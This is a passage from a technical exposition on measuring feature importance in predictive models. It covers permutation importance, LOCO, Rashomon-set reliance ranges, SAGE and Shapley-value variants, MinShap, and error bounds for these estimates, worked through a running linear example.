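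With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and networks ranked the two correlated features above the three other features with the same weight, and often above the feature with weight 1.2. Since the PFI of the true function is the same at every correlation, the inflated ranks must come from how the forests and networks differ from that function.

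More data helped only partly. In a variant where the two correlated features had weight 0.8, their correct average rank among the ten features was 4, with 1 being the least important. When the correlation was strong, their estimated average rank fell as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 examples, but never below 5.

A smaller experiment shows why forests go wrong. The outcome is x1 plus noise, and x2 is an irrelevant feature with a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Each forest learns from 200 points, which lie close to the diagonal of a square. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training points in the same leaf, the box of feature values defined by its splits. There are almost no points where x1 is high and x2 is low, so a leaf covering that corner has to extend to points where both values are high in some trees, and to points where both are low in others. The forest's prediction in the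 corner therefore depends on x2 as well as x1, and x2 receives importance even though the true function does not depend on it.

Neural networks had a problem with variance, as the predictions of 100 networks trained on such data agreed near the diagonal but varied more away from it. For forests, extrapolation is only part of the explanation. Hooker and Mentch add that a forest makes more splits in total on two correlated features with the same effect, which reduces its bias near the edges of the data and raises both scores.

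In their real-data example, a forest predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high on the forest's permutation measure but low when they shuffled temperature and retrained the forest. Selecting features by the first ranking could have kept temperature and dropped the year. The example is weaker evidence of extrapolation than the simulations because temperature shares information with the season and the month. Retraining without temperature would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, even if the original forest extrapolated perfectly.

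Hooker and Mentch recommend dropping the feature and refitting, redrawing it conditionally, or explaining a simpler model trained to approximate the original one. The first two avoid the unrealistic inputs but don't measure how much the fitted model relies on the feature. Both give X2 a score of 0 in the running example, although B uses it. If the concern is a faulty sensor or a corrupted column, the model will receive unrealistic combinations, and the PFI of 5.2 under C is a fair warning. It is misleading as evidence that X2 matters for Y.

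### The limit of Breiman's measure

Breiman's forest measure, also called mean decrease accuracy (MDA), permutes a feature's values in each tree's left-out examples. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, worked out what it converges to as the data grow. They first had to establish which version to study, because four software packages, each with about half a million users in 2020, contained three different ones.

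| Version | How it measures the rise in squared error | Limiting formula for X1 in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Train/test | The whole forest, on separate test data | 2 |
| Breiman–Cutler | Each tree on its own left-out examples, then averaged over trees | 2 |
| Ishwaran–Kogalur | The whole forest, using for each example only the trees that left it out | 1 |

The first two versions converge to E[(μ(X) − μ(X(j→Z)))²], which is the PFI of the Bayes predictor. The third shuffles the feature separately for every tree and averages the trees' predictions before computing the loss. Its limit therefore contains the average of μ(X(j→Z)) over the draws, which removes one source of variance.

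Given the other features, μ(X) and μ(X(j→Z)) are independent, so their expected squared difference splits into two variances and a squared difference between their means. After averaging over the other features, the limit of the first two versions is

LOCO(j) + E[Var(μ(X(j→Z)) | X without j)] + E[(m − m′)²]

where m is the mean of μ(X) given the other features, and m′ is the same mean after the independent replacement. For X1 the three terms are 0.36, 1 and 0.64. The Ishwaran–Kogalur version omits the middle term, which is the decorrelated importance of Verdinelli and Wasserman.

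The last term is zero when the features are independent and grows with their dependence. Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for it, but it has one when μ is a sum of separate functions of each feature. It is then the variance of the part of feature j's contribution that the other features can predict, and LOCO is the variance of the rest. The two add up to the full variance of the contribution, which for X1 is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

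This pattern does not hold when features interact. Let X1 and X2 be standard normal with correlation ρ, and let μ be their product. The LOCO importance of either feature is 1 − ρ², while its PFI is 2 + 2ρ². Raising ρ from 0 to 0.8 reduces the accuracy lost without the feature from 1 to 0.36, but increases its PFI from 2 to 3.28. Someone using PFI to decide which features to drop would be misled about how the correlation changed this loss of accuracy. Bénard and colleagues conclude that PFI is poorly suited both to finding a small set of predictive features and to ranking all the influential ones, although they accept it for ranking when there are no interactions.

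Their theorem assumes that the features fill a cube, with a density above some positive constant, and that the trees learn the true function there as the data grow. Every shuffled point then eventually has training data near it, so the limit describes the measure once extrapolation is no longer a problem. Normally distributed features do not meet the density assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee the values in the table for a real forest. Those values come from evaluating the limiting formulas.

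The same researchers propose the Sobol-MDA, which estimates LOCO without retraining. It removes a feature from a tree by sending each example down both branches wherever the tree splits on that feature, so an example can end up in several leaves. The new prediction is the average outcome of the training examples that reach the same collection of leaves. The increase in squared error, divided by the variance of Y, converges to the normalised LOCO importance, which is 0.18 for X1. With p features, the time to calculate one feature's importance does not depend on p, whereas the time to refit the forest for every feature grows with p².

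### When permutation importance is a property of the data

Researchers disagree about whether permutation feature importance (PFI) has an estimand. Merrick defines it as a difference between two risks. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* calls it a heuristic that does not converge to a meaningful population quantity, but later defines it as a difference in risk and analyses the error in estimating it.

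For a fixed model, Merrick's definition gives the score a true value however strongly the features are correlated, provided that the expected losses are finite. Using the score to describe the data instead of the model is harder. The natural choice for f is then the Bayes predictor, but the population determines the Bayes predictor only for inputs that can occur. Exact copies therefore cause the same problem here as for decorrelated importance. If X2 duplicates X1 and Y = X1, the predictors x1, (x1 + x2)/2 and 10x1 − 9x2 agree on every possible input, but the PFI of X2 (for variance 1) is 0 under the first, 0.5 under the second and 162 under the third.

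The 2026 paper excludes such cases by adopting the density assumption of Bénard and colleagues when it analyzes PFI. The population quantity then exists, and Bénard and colleagues proved that PFI converges to it for forests. The remaining objection is that this limit is not "meaningful", since it is a sum of three terms that respond differently to correlation. The paper cites earlier work by Scornet to support its claim that PFI is inconsistent, but according to Bénard and colleagues, that work concerned impurity importance, a different score that adds up how much a tree's splits on a feature improve its fit.

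PFI is well defined for any fitted model, and for the population if every combination of feature values can occur. Even then, a flexible model may need an enormous sample before its PFI is close to the population value. In the running example, every combination has positive density, but a sample of a billion cases would still be unlikely to include one where A and C differ.

### What holds for every good model

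Models A and B differ in risk by only 0.1, but they rely on X2 to different degrees. Auditing one model therefore shows little about which features another analyst's equally good model would use. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher and colleagues responded by studying all the good models at once.

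Fisher and colleagues define model reliance as the risk with the feature replaced divided by the risk with it intact, so a value of 1 means no reliance. A's reliance on X1 is 3, and B's reliance on X2 is 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36. The difference between the two risks is the PFI, and Fisher and colleagues explain that many of their results remain similar if the difference is used instead of the ratio.

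The Rashomon set contains every predictor in a hypothesis class F whose risk is within a margin ε of a reference predictor's:

{f in F : R(f) ≤ R(reference) + ε}

The reference model can be a rule already in use, such as an emergency room flowchart for judging the severity of injuries. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among the good models in the class. A low maximum means that no good model in the class relies much on the feature, while a high minimum means that every good model relies on it heavily.

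Take A as the reference, a margin of 0.1, and all linear predictors a·x1 + b·x2 as the class. The excess risk and the PFI of X2 are

excess risk = (1 − a)² + b² − 1.6(1 − a)b

PFI of X2 = 1.6(1 − a)b

Among predictors with an excess risk of at most 0.1, the PFI of X2 ranges from about −0.04 to 0.40. B and 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 both attain the maximum. Predictors such as (5x1 − x2)/6 attain the minimum. This predictor gives X2 a negative weight, although X2 is positively correlated with the part of Y that 5x1/6 leaves unexplained, so replacing the real values of X2 with noise lowers the expected loss. Fisher and colleagues note that models with negative reliance are typically suboptimal, as this one is.

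The range for X1 is about 0.60 to 4.20, which does not overlap the range for X2, so every linear predictor with risk at most 1.1 relies more on X1 than on X2. No single model could support a claim this strong. The result also depends on the margin ε. The highest PFI of X2 is 4ε, so a margin of 0.01 would reduce it to 0.04.

A feature's LOCO importance within the class determines whether a good model can omit the feature. Suppose the reference is the best predictor in the class. If the LOCO importance is greater than ε, every model in the Rashomon set uses the feature. If it is smaller, at least one model in the set does not, and the range of PFI values includes 0. X1 has a LOCO importance of 0.36, so every model in the set uses it when ε is 0.1. When ε is 0.4, the set would include 0.8x2, which does not use X1.

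The hypothesis class matters just as much. Predictor C is easily accurate enough for the set and is excluded only because it is not linear. If the class contained all functions, we could make the PFI of X2 as large as we liked without leaving the set, by adding larger numbers to the predictions in ever rarer regions of the feature space. A range computed for a flexible class may therefore mostly reflect behaviour that the data cannot test.

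### Estimating the range

Analysts have to estimate both the membership of the Rashomon set and the reliance of each member from a sample. Fisher and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the top of the true range satisfies

top(ε) ≤ estimated top(ε′) + q

ε′ = ε + 2B · √(log(3/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples, and B limits how far a model's loss can differ from the reference's on any single example. The proof first widens the margin from ε to ε′, so that the model with the highest true reliance very probably belongs to the estimated set. The term q then allows for error in estimating that model's reliance:

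q = s/l − (s − c√(log(6/δ)/n)) / (l + c√(log(6/δ)/2n))

In this formula, c is the largest possible loss on one example, s is an upper limit on the average loss after replacement, and l is a positive lower limit on the average loss before it. A matching bound holds for the bottom of the range. Neither bound requires a limit on the complexity of the class, but a more flexible class has more models to search, so its range is wider. Fisher and colleagues do need to limit complexity to show that the range is not needlessly wide.

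Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, so that B, c and s can all be 1, and the average loss is at least 0.1. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin grows by 0.029 and q is about 1.5. An error of 1.5 is large for a ratio in which 1 means no reliance and 2 means the loss doubles. Fisher and colleagues describe the resulting intervals as impractically wide. They use the theorem to argue that the estimated range is sensible, and they measure its sampling error with the bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on random resamples of the data.

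Their main application is to COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Outsiders cannot shuffle the inputs of a secret model, but they can train their own models to predict its published scores. Fisher and colleagues did this with criminal records from Broward County, Florida, using a broad class of flexible models. They computed the most and the least a model in this class could rely on race and sex while still predicting the COMPAS score fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and possible unmeasured proxies for them were probably not the dominant predictive factors in the score.

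This inference assumes only that some accurate model in the class relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS does. That is a weaker assumption than COMPAS itself belonging to the class, but outsiders still can't verify it. A model with a low reliance on race may also still use racial information. If another column in the records closely tracks race, the model can get the information from that column, which doesn't change when race is shuffled.

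### Beyond a separate range for each feature

Separate ranges for each feature don't show how reliance on one feature limits reliance on another. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) represents each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each feature, so the Rashomon set becomes a cloud of points. In the running example, linear predictors with a PFI of only about 0.6 for X1 have a PFI of about 0.4 for X2, because they need X2 to make up for the lost accuracy. The separate ranges would also allow such a predictor to have a PFI near 0 for X2, but the cloud contains no such point.

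A range also doesn't show whether many models are near its extremes or only one. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) therefore uses the distribution of importance over the good models (the Rashomon set), and it accepts any measure of a single model's reliance on a feature. The paper was also motivated by its experimental finding that existing importance measures computed over this set were unstable.

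The distribution of PFI across a Rashomon set can be much more informative than its range. If every pair of weights (a, b) in the running example's Rashomon set counts equally, the mean PFI of X2 is about 0.09, and only 17% of the predictors have a PFI above 0.2. B is then unusual as well as extreme. But this result depends on counting the pairs equally, a choice that the range did not require. Early stopping from zero weights favours predictors near B, whereas least squares with plenty of data favours predictors near A, so the distribution of models that analysts produce could be quite different.

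Computation limits all of these methods. Fisher and colleagues gave procedures for linear and kernel-based models but called the problem open for neural networks. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* cites later work that derives the range for random forests. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* observed in 2026 that estimates of whole distributions over a model class existed only for simple models. It recommended averaging the models' predictions before measuring importance instead of averaging their importance scores.

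## Dividing a model's accuracy among its features

LOCO, PFI and CFI all score a feature against the complete set of other features, and the scores do not sum to the model's total gain in accuracy, as the exclusive-or coins and the two near-identical measurements showed. To report how much of a model's accuracy each feature provides, an analyst needs a rule for dividing accuracy that several features produce together, or that any one of them could produce alone.

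### The value of a subset

Such a rule starts from the value of every subset S of the features, which is the reduction in risk that the subset provides. Covert and colleagues define two versions. One describes the population:

v(S) = lowest risk of any constant prediction − lowest risk of any predictor that uses only S

In the running example, v is 0 for the empty set, 1 for X1 alone, 0.64 for X2 alone and 1 for both.

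The other version describes a fixed predictor f. It averages f's predictions over the features outside S, given the values of those in S:

f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

v_f(S) = R(f_∅) − R(f_S)

The two versions agree when f is the Bayes predictor and the loss is squared error, because f_S is then E[Y | X_S], the best prediction of Y from the features in S. They also agree for the Bayes predictor when the loss is the negative log-likelihood. In that case, v(S) is the mutual information between Y and the features in S, the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing those features.

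### Shapley's formula and its axioms

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley studied how players who earn a joint profit should divide it. If the features are the players and v is the profit, feature j receives

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

where p is the number of features and the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain j. The factor in square brackets is the share of the p! possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The formula therefore averages what j adds when we introduce the features one at a time in a random order.

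Two features can be added in only two orders, and each feature's score is its average contribution over both. X1 adds 1 if it comes first and 0.36 if it comes second, so it scores 0.68. X2 adds 0.64 if first and 0 if second, so it scores 0.32.

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set.
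- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset containing neither of them have equal scores.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any subset scores 0.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

The formula gives each coin in the exclusive-or example 0.125, half of the total. Each of the near-identical measurements gets about 0.50, compared with 0.005 under LOCO.

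Engineers who study computer simulations use the same formula and call the resulting scores Shapley effects. Their value function is Var(E[f(X) | X_S]), the part of the output's variance that the inputs in S account for. Covert and colleagues credit the statistician Art Owen with connecting these scores to the Sobol indices. With two inputs, the Shapley effect is halfway between the first-order and the total index. With more inputs, it lies between them if the inputs are independent, because the formula then splits each interaction's variance equally among the inputs involved.

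Shapley effects do not depend on Y. Predictor B is symmetric in its two inputs, so each has a Shapley effect of 0.45, half the variance of B's output. Applying the same formula to B's risk gives 0.63 for X1 and 0.27 for X2, because X1 predicts Y better. The two approaches agree when the loss is squared error and f is E[Y | X].

In 2020 Brian Williamson and Jean Feng applied Shapley's formula to the best predictiveness attainable with each subset of features, the quantity that Williamson and colleagues had used for LOCO. On the R² scale, X1 scores 0.34 and X2 scores 0.16, which add up to the R² of 0.5.

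### SAGE

The Shapley values of v_f are called SAGE values, for Shapley additive global importance. Computing them exactly is possible only for a few features, since a hospital model with 202 measurements has more than 10^60 subsets. Covert and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Draw a random example and a random order of the features. Start with the model's average prediction and its loss on this example.
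2. Reveal the next feature in the order. Fill in the features that are still hidden with several random draws, average the model's predictions over the draws, and compute the loss.
3. Credit the feature just revealed with the fall in loss, or charge it with the rise.
4. Continue until no feature is hidden. Then repeat with new examples and orders, and average each feature's credits.

The procedure never retrains the model, and the variance of the estimates falls in proportion to the number of repetitions.

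To match the definition, step 2 should draw the hidden features from their distribution given the revealed ones. In practice, Covert and colleagues draw them without regard to the revealed features (marginal sampling). They acknowledge that the procedure then estimates a different quantity.

"Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures" tests how well the scores add up on five datasets, by training new models on thousands of random subsets of the features and comparing each model's performance with the total score of its features. The correlation for SAGE was 0.99 on bank marketing data and 0.49 on images of handwritten digits. Scores from removing one feature and retraining had a correlation of −0.45 on the digits, because neighbouring pixels can replace one another. The correlation for permutation importance was within about 0.003 of SAGE's on every dataset,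 so these results give little reason to prefer SAGE to the simpler method.

### How the removal method changes the scores

The running example shows how much the scores depend on the predictor and on the way we hide features.

| Predictor and removal method | Value of X1 alone | Value of X2 alone | Value of both | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor for each subset | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
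| A, conditional | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| A, marginal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, conditional | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| B, marginal | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The two features score 0.68 and 0.32 with the best predictors, and 0.55 and 0.35 with B under marginal removal. Part of the difference comes from B's excess risk of 0.1, which lowers the total from 1 to 0.9. Under conditional removal, this excess risk lowers each feature's score by 0.05.

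Marginal removal moves another 0.08 from X1 to X2. When only X1 is visible, conditional removal fills in X2 with its expected value of 0.8x1, and B predicts 0.9x1. Marginal removal fills in X2 with its overall mean of 0, so B predicts x1/2. This lowers the value of X1 alone by 0.24 and that of X2 alone by 0.08. With two features, the gap between their scores equals the gap between these two values, so both gaps shrink from 0.36 to 0.20.

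Under conditional removal, B also does better with X1 alone than with both features. Averaging over X2 given X1 corrects most of B's mistake, so the resulting predictor, 0.9x1, has a risk of 1.01, compared with 1.1 for B. The scores therefore describe a set of predictors derived from B, most of which nobody will deploy.

Neither removal method suits every purpose. Conditional removal gives X2 a score of 0.32 for predictor A, even though A does not use x2. It also gives exact copies of a feature equal scores, whichever copy the model uses. Marginal removal gives every unused feature a score of 0, but Covert and colleagues point out that race can then score 0 in a model that relies on postcodes.

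Marginal scores can also miss a dependence that PFI detects. In the earlier example of the model x1 − x2, X2 is an exact copy of X1 and neither is related to Y. The PFI of each feature is 2. Under marginal removal, revealing the first feature raises the risk by 1 and then revealing the second lowers it by 1, in either order, so both have a Shapley value of 0. In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, most features of the linear model had negative marginal SAGE values. The paper gives no guidance on what these values imply about the data.

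Conditional SAGE values are easier to interpret. Ewald and colleagues prove that, for an optimal model under squared loss or negative log-likelihood, a nonzero score means that Y depends on the feature given some subset of the others. For negative log-likelihood, the converse also holds, so the score is positive for every strongly or weakly relevant feature and zero for every irrelevant one. Unlike LOCO, SAGE therefore detects weakly relevant features, but it cannot distinguish them from strongly relevant ones.

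Another variant averages the loss over the random draws instead of averaging the predictions first. Hué, Hurlin and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*, use it to divide any performance measure of a fixed model, including the AUC, among the model's features. Their baseline is the performance the model would have if the outcome were independent of all the features. For the AUC this is 0.5, the level of random guessing. For squared loss it is worse than the performance of a constant prediction. B's baseline risk is 2.9, and the reduction of 1.8 from that baseline splits into 1.0 for X1 and 0.8 for X2.

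Hué and colleagues suggest comparing such scores between training and test data. In an invented example, the AUC falls from 0.90 in training to 0.78 in testing, and a change in one feature's score accounts for the entire drop, which identifies that feature as the source of the overfitting.

### Credit for features that are not needed

A feature can have a positive Shapley value even if the best predictor does not need it. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which X1 affects X2, X2 affects X3, and X3 affects Y. X1 has variance 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent noise of variance 1. Since Y equals X3 plus noise, X1 and X2 do not help predict Y once X3 is known. The table shows how much each feature reduces the risk for each order in which the features can be added.

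| Order | X1 adds | X2 adds | X3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

Of the total reduction of 3, X1 and X2 together receive 7/6, or 39%, although X3 alone achieves the whole reduction. An analyst who kept every feature with a positive score would keep all three. X1's credit comes from orders in which it is added before both X2 and X3. That credit is reasonable if X2 and X3 might be missing when the model is used, but irrelevant if X3 is always recorded.

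Zheng and Raskutti cite *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* by Kumar and colleagues (2020) for the point that redundant features can receive credit. This happens because a feature's credit is an average of contributions that are never negative, so one positive contribution makes the average positive.

### Do the axioms suit importance?

Efficiency is a natural requirement for dividing a profit, because people can't pay out more than they earned. Importance isn't obviously limited in this way. If either of two nearly identical blood tests is enough for an accurate diagnosis, we could reasonably call both very important, or call neither important while the other is available. Under efficiency, the two tests must share the credit, so a test's score depends on how many similar tests are in the data.

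Adding copies of one feature can even lower the score of a different feature. If the data in the running example contain m copies of X2, the score of X1 is 0.36 + 0.64/(m + 1). With four copies, X1 scores 0.49 and the copies together score 0.51, more than half of the total, although they add nothing once X1 is known.

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which copying a feature reverses the ranking. Three independent binary features F1, F2 and F3 determine Y, which is true when F1 and at least one of F2 and F3 are true. With mutual information as the value function, the Shapley values are 0.65 for F1 and 0.15 each for F2 and F3. After three copies of F1 are added, each of the four identical features scores 0.15, while F2 and F3 score 0.18 each and rank highest. Catav and colleagues focus on disease research, where a scientist who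 suspects one mechanism and measures many of the proteins it triggers would lower each protein's score by measuring the others.

They replace Shapley's axioms with three others. A feature's importance must be at least its LOCO score. Deleting other features from the data must not increase it. Subject to these two conditions, it must be as small as possible. Only one score satisfies all three, the largest amount that the feature adds to any subset:

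max over S of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)

To see why, suppose we delete every feature except j and those in some subset S. The LOCO score of j in the reduced data is v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), so by the first axiom its importance there is at least that large. By the second axiom, its importance in the full data is at least as large as in the reduced data. This holds for every S, so the importance of j in the full data must be at least the maximum of these differences, and the third axiom rules out anything larger.

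F1 then scores 0.75 and the other two score 0.25 each, however many copies of F1 the data contain. But the scores no longer add up to the total reduction in risk. In the running example, X1 scores 1 and X2 scores 0.64, although together they reduce the risk by only 1. This score is also even worse than the Shapley value at finding features that a model could do without.

*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) objects that the first axiom gives importance to suppressor variables, which help prediction only by removing noise from another feature. Suppose Y is a standard normal variable and we measure M = Y + N, where N is independent noise of variance 1. N alone does not help predict Y, but M and N together determine it exactly. M alone reduces the risk by 0.5 and both together reduce it by 1, so N has a LOCO score of 0.5, and the axiom requires an importance at least that high. The paper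 replaces this axiom with a "blood relation" axiom, under which suppressor variables score zero. This suits someone looking for factors related to a disease, but a hospital that wants accurate predictions would still benefit from recording N.

### What linearity provides

The risk is an average of losses over cases, so linearity makes each SAGE value the average of Shapley values computed on the loss for individual cases. For example, an analyst can calculate scores for each hospital ward and average them, weighted by the number of patients, to get the scores for the whole hospital.

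The axiom applies to value functions rather than to predictors. B is the average of the predictors x1 and x2. Under marginal removal, X1 has a score of 1 for the predictor x1, and X2 has a score of 0.6 for the predictor x2. The feature that each predictor doesn't use has a score of 0. Averaging these scores gives 0.5 for X1 and 0.3 for X2, but B's scores are 0.55 and 0.35 because averaging the predictions reduces the risk by an extra 0.1, which the two features share equally.

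Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, prove that the maximum score lacks this consistency. They require a subset's overall value to be the average of its values for individual cases, and a feature's overall importance to be the average of its importance for individual cases. A maximum cannot always meet both requirements. Suppose that for half of all patients a feature adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, and that the reverse is true for the other half. Each patient's maximum is 1, but on average the feature adds 0.5 in either position, so the overall maximum is 0.5.

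Their other theorem concerns Shapley values. They argue that if a model predicts the outcome perfectly, a feature should be as important to the model as it is in the data. They prove that Shapley-based scores can meet this requirement only if every subset of features has a value of zero in the data. The proof uses duplicated features, such as height in centimetres and in inches. The two are equally informative about the outcome, but a perfect model may use only one of them.

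The theorem describes the conflict well for marginal removal, which gives the unused copy a score of 0. It does not seem to apply to conditional SAGE. All perfect models make the same predictions on inputs that can occur, and conditional removal uses only such inputs, so the models' scores agree. Under squared loss, they also agree with the scores from the best predictor for each subset. This consistency requires crediting features that the model ignores, so it is of little use to an engineer who wants to know which column the model uses.

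### The case for averaging

Covert and colleagues defend averaging over all subsets because it detects duplicate features, which removal scores miss, and interactions, which scores for features used alone miss. Zheng and Raskutti also accept that averages are more stable than scores based on a single comparison, particularly when features are correlated.

Suppose we do not know which other features will be available, and consider every number of them, from none to all, equally likely. The Shapley value is then the expected reduction in risk from adding the feature. Whether this expectation is useful depends on the analyst's situation, which the axioms do not settle. It may suit a research group that is choosing measurements for studies it has not yet designed. For a hospital that already records 201 measurements and is considering one more, the relevant quantity is the LOCO score.

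### Taking the minimum

Zheng and Raskutti's MinShap makes the same comparisons as the Shapley value, but instead of averaging them, it takes the smallest amount that a feature adds to any subset of the other features. A feature therefore scores above zero only if it helps when added to every subset.

| Rule | X1, X2 in the running example | Each coin in the exclusive-or | Each near-copy | X1, X2, X3 in the chain |
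|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.36, 0 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.33, 0.83, 1.83 |
| Maximum | 1, 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Minimum | 0.36, 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0, 0, 1 |

The method relies on a condition called null monotonicity, which means that if a feature adds nothing to a subset S, it also adds nothing to any larger subset that contains S. Under this condition, the minimum is zero exactly when the LOCO score is zero. The LOCO score is one of the contributions that MinShap compares, so if it is zero, the minimum is too. Conversely, if the minimum is zero, the feature adds nothing to some subset, so it also adds nothing to the full set of other features, and its LOCO score is zero. With perfect knowledge of the population, MinShap would therefore select the same features as LOCO, so any advantage must come from estimation.

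The exclusive-or example violates the condition, since neither coin helps predict Y until the other is known. Both minimums are zero, so MinShap discards two features that together predict Y perfectly. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it, never because effects happen to cancel. They also assume that Y does not affect any feature. They derive null monotonicity from these two assumptions.

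An example in the paper by Harel and colleagues shows that the derivation is incorrect. Smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum, and doctors recommend gum for earaches. A researcher predicts cancer from gum chewing and earaches, without data on smoking. Earaches alone don't help predict cancer. But among people who chew gum, those without an earache are more likely to be smokers, so earaches do help once gum chewing is known. Cancer affects neither feature, and no causal effects cancel out. The proof in *MinShap* covers only shared effects that Y causes, and omits those, like gum chewing, that share a hidden cause with Y.

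MinShap's conclusion can still hold if the data include every common cause. Only the direct causes of Y then have positive LOCO scores, and under faithfulness a direct cause is informative about Y whatever other features are known. But if smoking is unmeasured, MinShap would discard earaches even though they improve the prediction.

Zheng and Raskutti tested the method on four simulated models with 20 features and 3,000 examples each. They measured stability by the average overlap between the sets of features selected in repeated simulations, where 1 means identical sets. MinShap scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and LOCO between 0.67 and 0.74. When they ran LOCO on many subsamples and kept the features it selected most often, its stability rose to between 0.72 and 1.00, though this took much longer to compute. With small samples, MinShap missed many relevant features, and LOCO was more accurate.

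On California house prices, MinShap with a random forest selected only income, latitude and longitude, while LOCO selected seven of the eight features. The mean squared error was 0.346 with MinShap's selection and 0.320 with LOCO's, so some of the features MinShap discarded were probably not redundant. With boosted trees, the difference was negligible.

### Dividing the loss along a path

Exact division of a total does not require Shapley's formula. Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Model Fit*, a working paper dated June 2026, divides the reduction in expected loss by moving each case's inputs in a straight line from a baseline x⁰ to their actual values x. At each point on the line, the gradient of the loss gives the effect of a small change in each feature. Feature j receives

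C(j) = −E[ (xj − x⁰j) · ∫ ∂L/∂xj dt ]

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual inputs. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the contributions sum to the loss at the baseline minus the loss at the actual inputs, averaged over cases.

For predictor B with a baseline of zero, the calculation gives 0.55 for X1 and 0.35 for X2, the same scores as marginal SAGE. The two methods agree for any linear model under squared loss if the baseline is the mean of the features, because both split the effect of each pair of features equally. They can differ for models with more complicated interactions, where Hentschel's scores depend on the chosen path.

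The method's main advantage is speed, since one gradient calculation covers all the features at once. Hentschel reports that the method is orders of magnitude faster than SAGE. But the path can pass through inputs that never occur, such as a coin halfway between heads and tails, so the scores may depend on model behaviour that the training data did not constrain.

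## Estimating importance from data: errors, intervals and tests

The numbers given so far for the running example come from a fully known population. An analyst with a sample can only estimate them. The size of the error depends on whether the estimand describes an existing model or the best possible predictor.

### One fixed model

PFI and CFI are easy to estimate for a fixed model. Each test case gives one difference,

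D = loss with the feature replaced − loss with the feature intact

and the importance is the population mean of D. If the test cases are independent and the replacement values come from outside the test set, the differences are independent too, and the estimate is an ordinary sample mean.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of such a mean whatever the distribution of D, provided that D has a known range. If D lies between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

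|estimate − importance| ≤ √(2 log(2/δ) / n)

With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.027. To make 100 intervals hold simultaneously, we divide δ by 100, which raises the right-hand side only to about 0.041 because δ enters through a logarithm.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every difference is −1 or 1. The usual normal approximation, with a margin of error of 1.96 standard deviations divided by √n, gives narrower intervals when most differences are small. It also works for squared loss, which has no upper limit. For X2 under predictor B, the differences have a standard deviation of about 1.58, so 10,000 test cases estimate the PFI of 0.4 to within about 0.03.

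Such an interval shows that B relies on X2, but gives no information about the best attainable predictor, x1, for which the PFI of X2 is 0. More test data would only narrow the interval around 0.4.

The same bounds apply to the difference in risk between two fitted models, as in the 2016 version of LOCO. If the target is a learning method, the analyst must train it repeatedly on different splits of the data. The training sets overlap, so the results are correlated and the usual standard error is too small. Burk and colleagues implement a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which multiplies the variance of a single result by 1/J + (test size / training size) instead of 1/J, where J is the number of splits. With 25 splits that each use 90% of the data for training, the correction nearly doubles the standard error. Burk and colleagues leave out the intervals that Covert and colleagues proposed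 for SAGE, because nobody has established how often they contain the true value.

### From fitted models to the best attainable risk

LOCO importance is a difference between two best attainable risks, so its estimate also has an error from imperfect training. Williamson and colleagues split the error in estimating one of these risks into three parts. Write b for the Bayes predictor, f for the trained model and Rₙ for the average loss on test data. Then

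Rₙ(f) − R(b) = (Rₙ(b) − R(b)) + (R(f) − R(b)) + r

The first bracket is the sampling error for a fixed predictor and shrinks like 1/√n. The second is the excess risk of f. The remainder r is the difference between the sampling errors of f and b, and it shrinks faster than 1/√n if f approaches b.

Flexible learners approach b slowly, but their excess risk can still become negligible next to the sampling error. Because b minimises the risk, small errors in the predictor have only a second-order effect on it. Under squared loss, the excess risk is exactly E[(f(X) − b(X))²]. If the root-mean-square distance between f and b shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the excess risk shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) and eventually becomes negligible. Williamson and colleagues require this rate for both the full and the reduced model.

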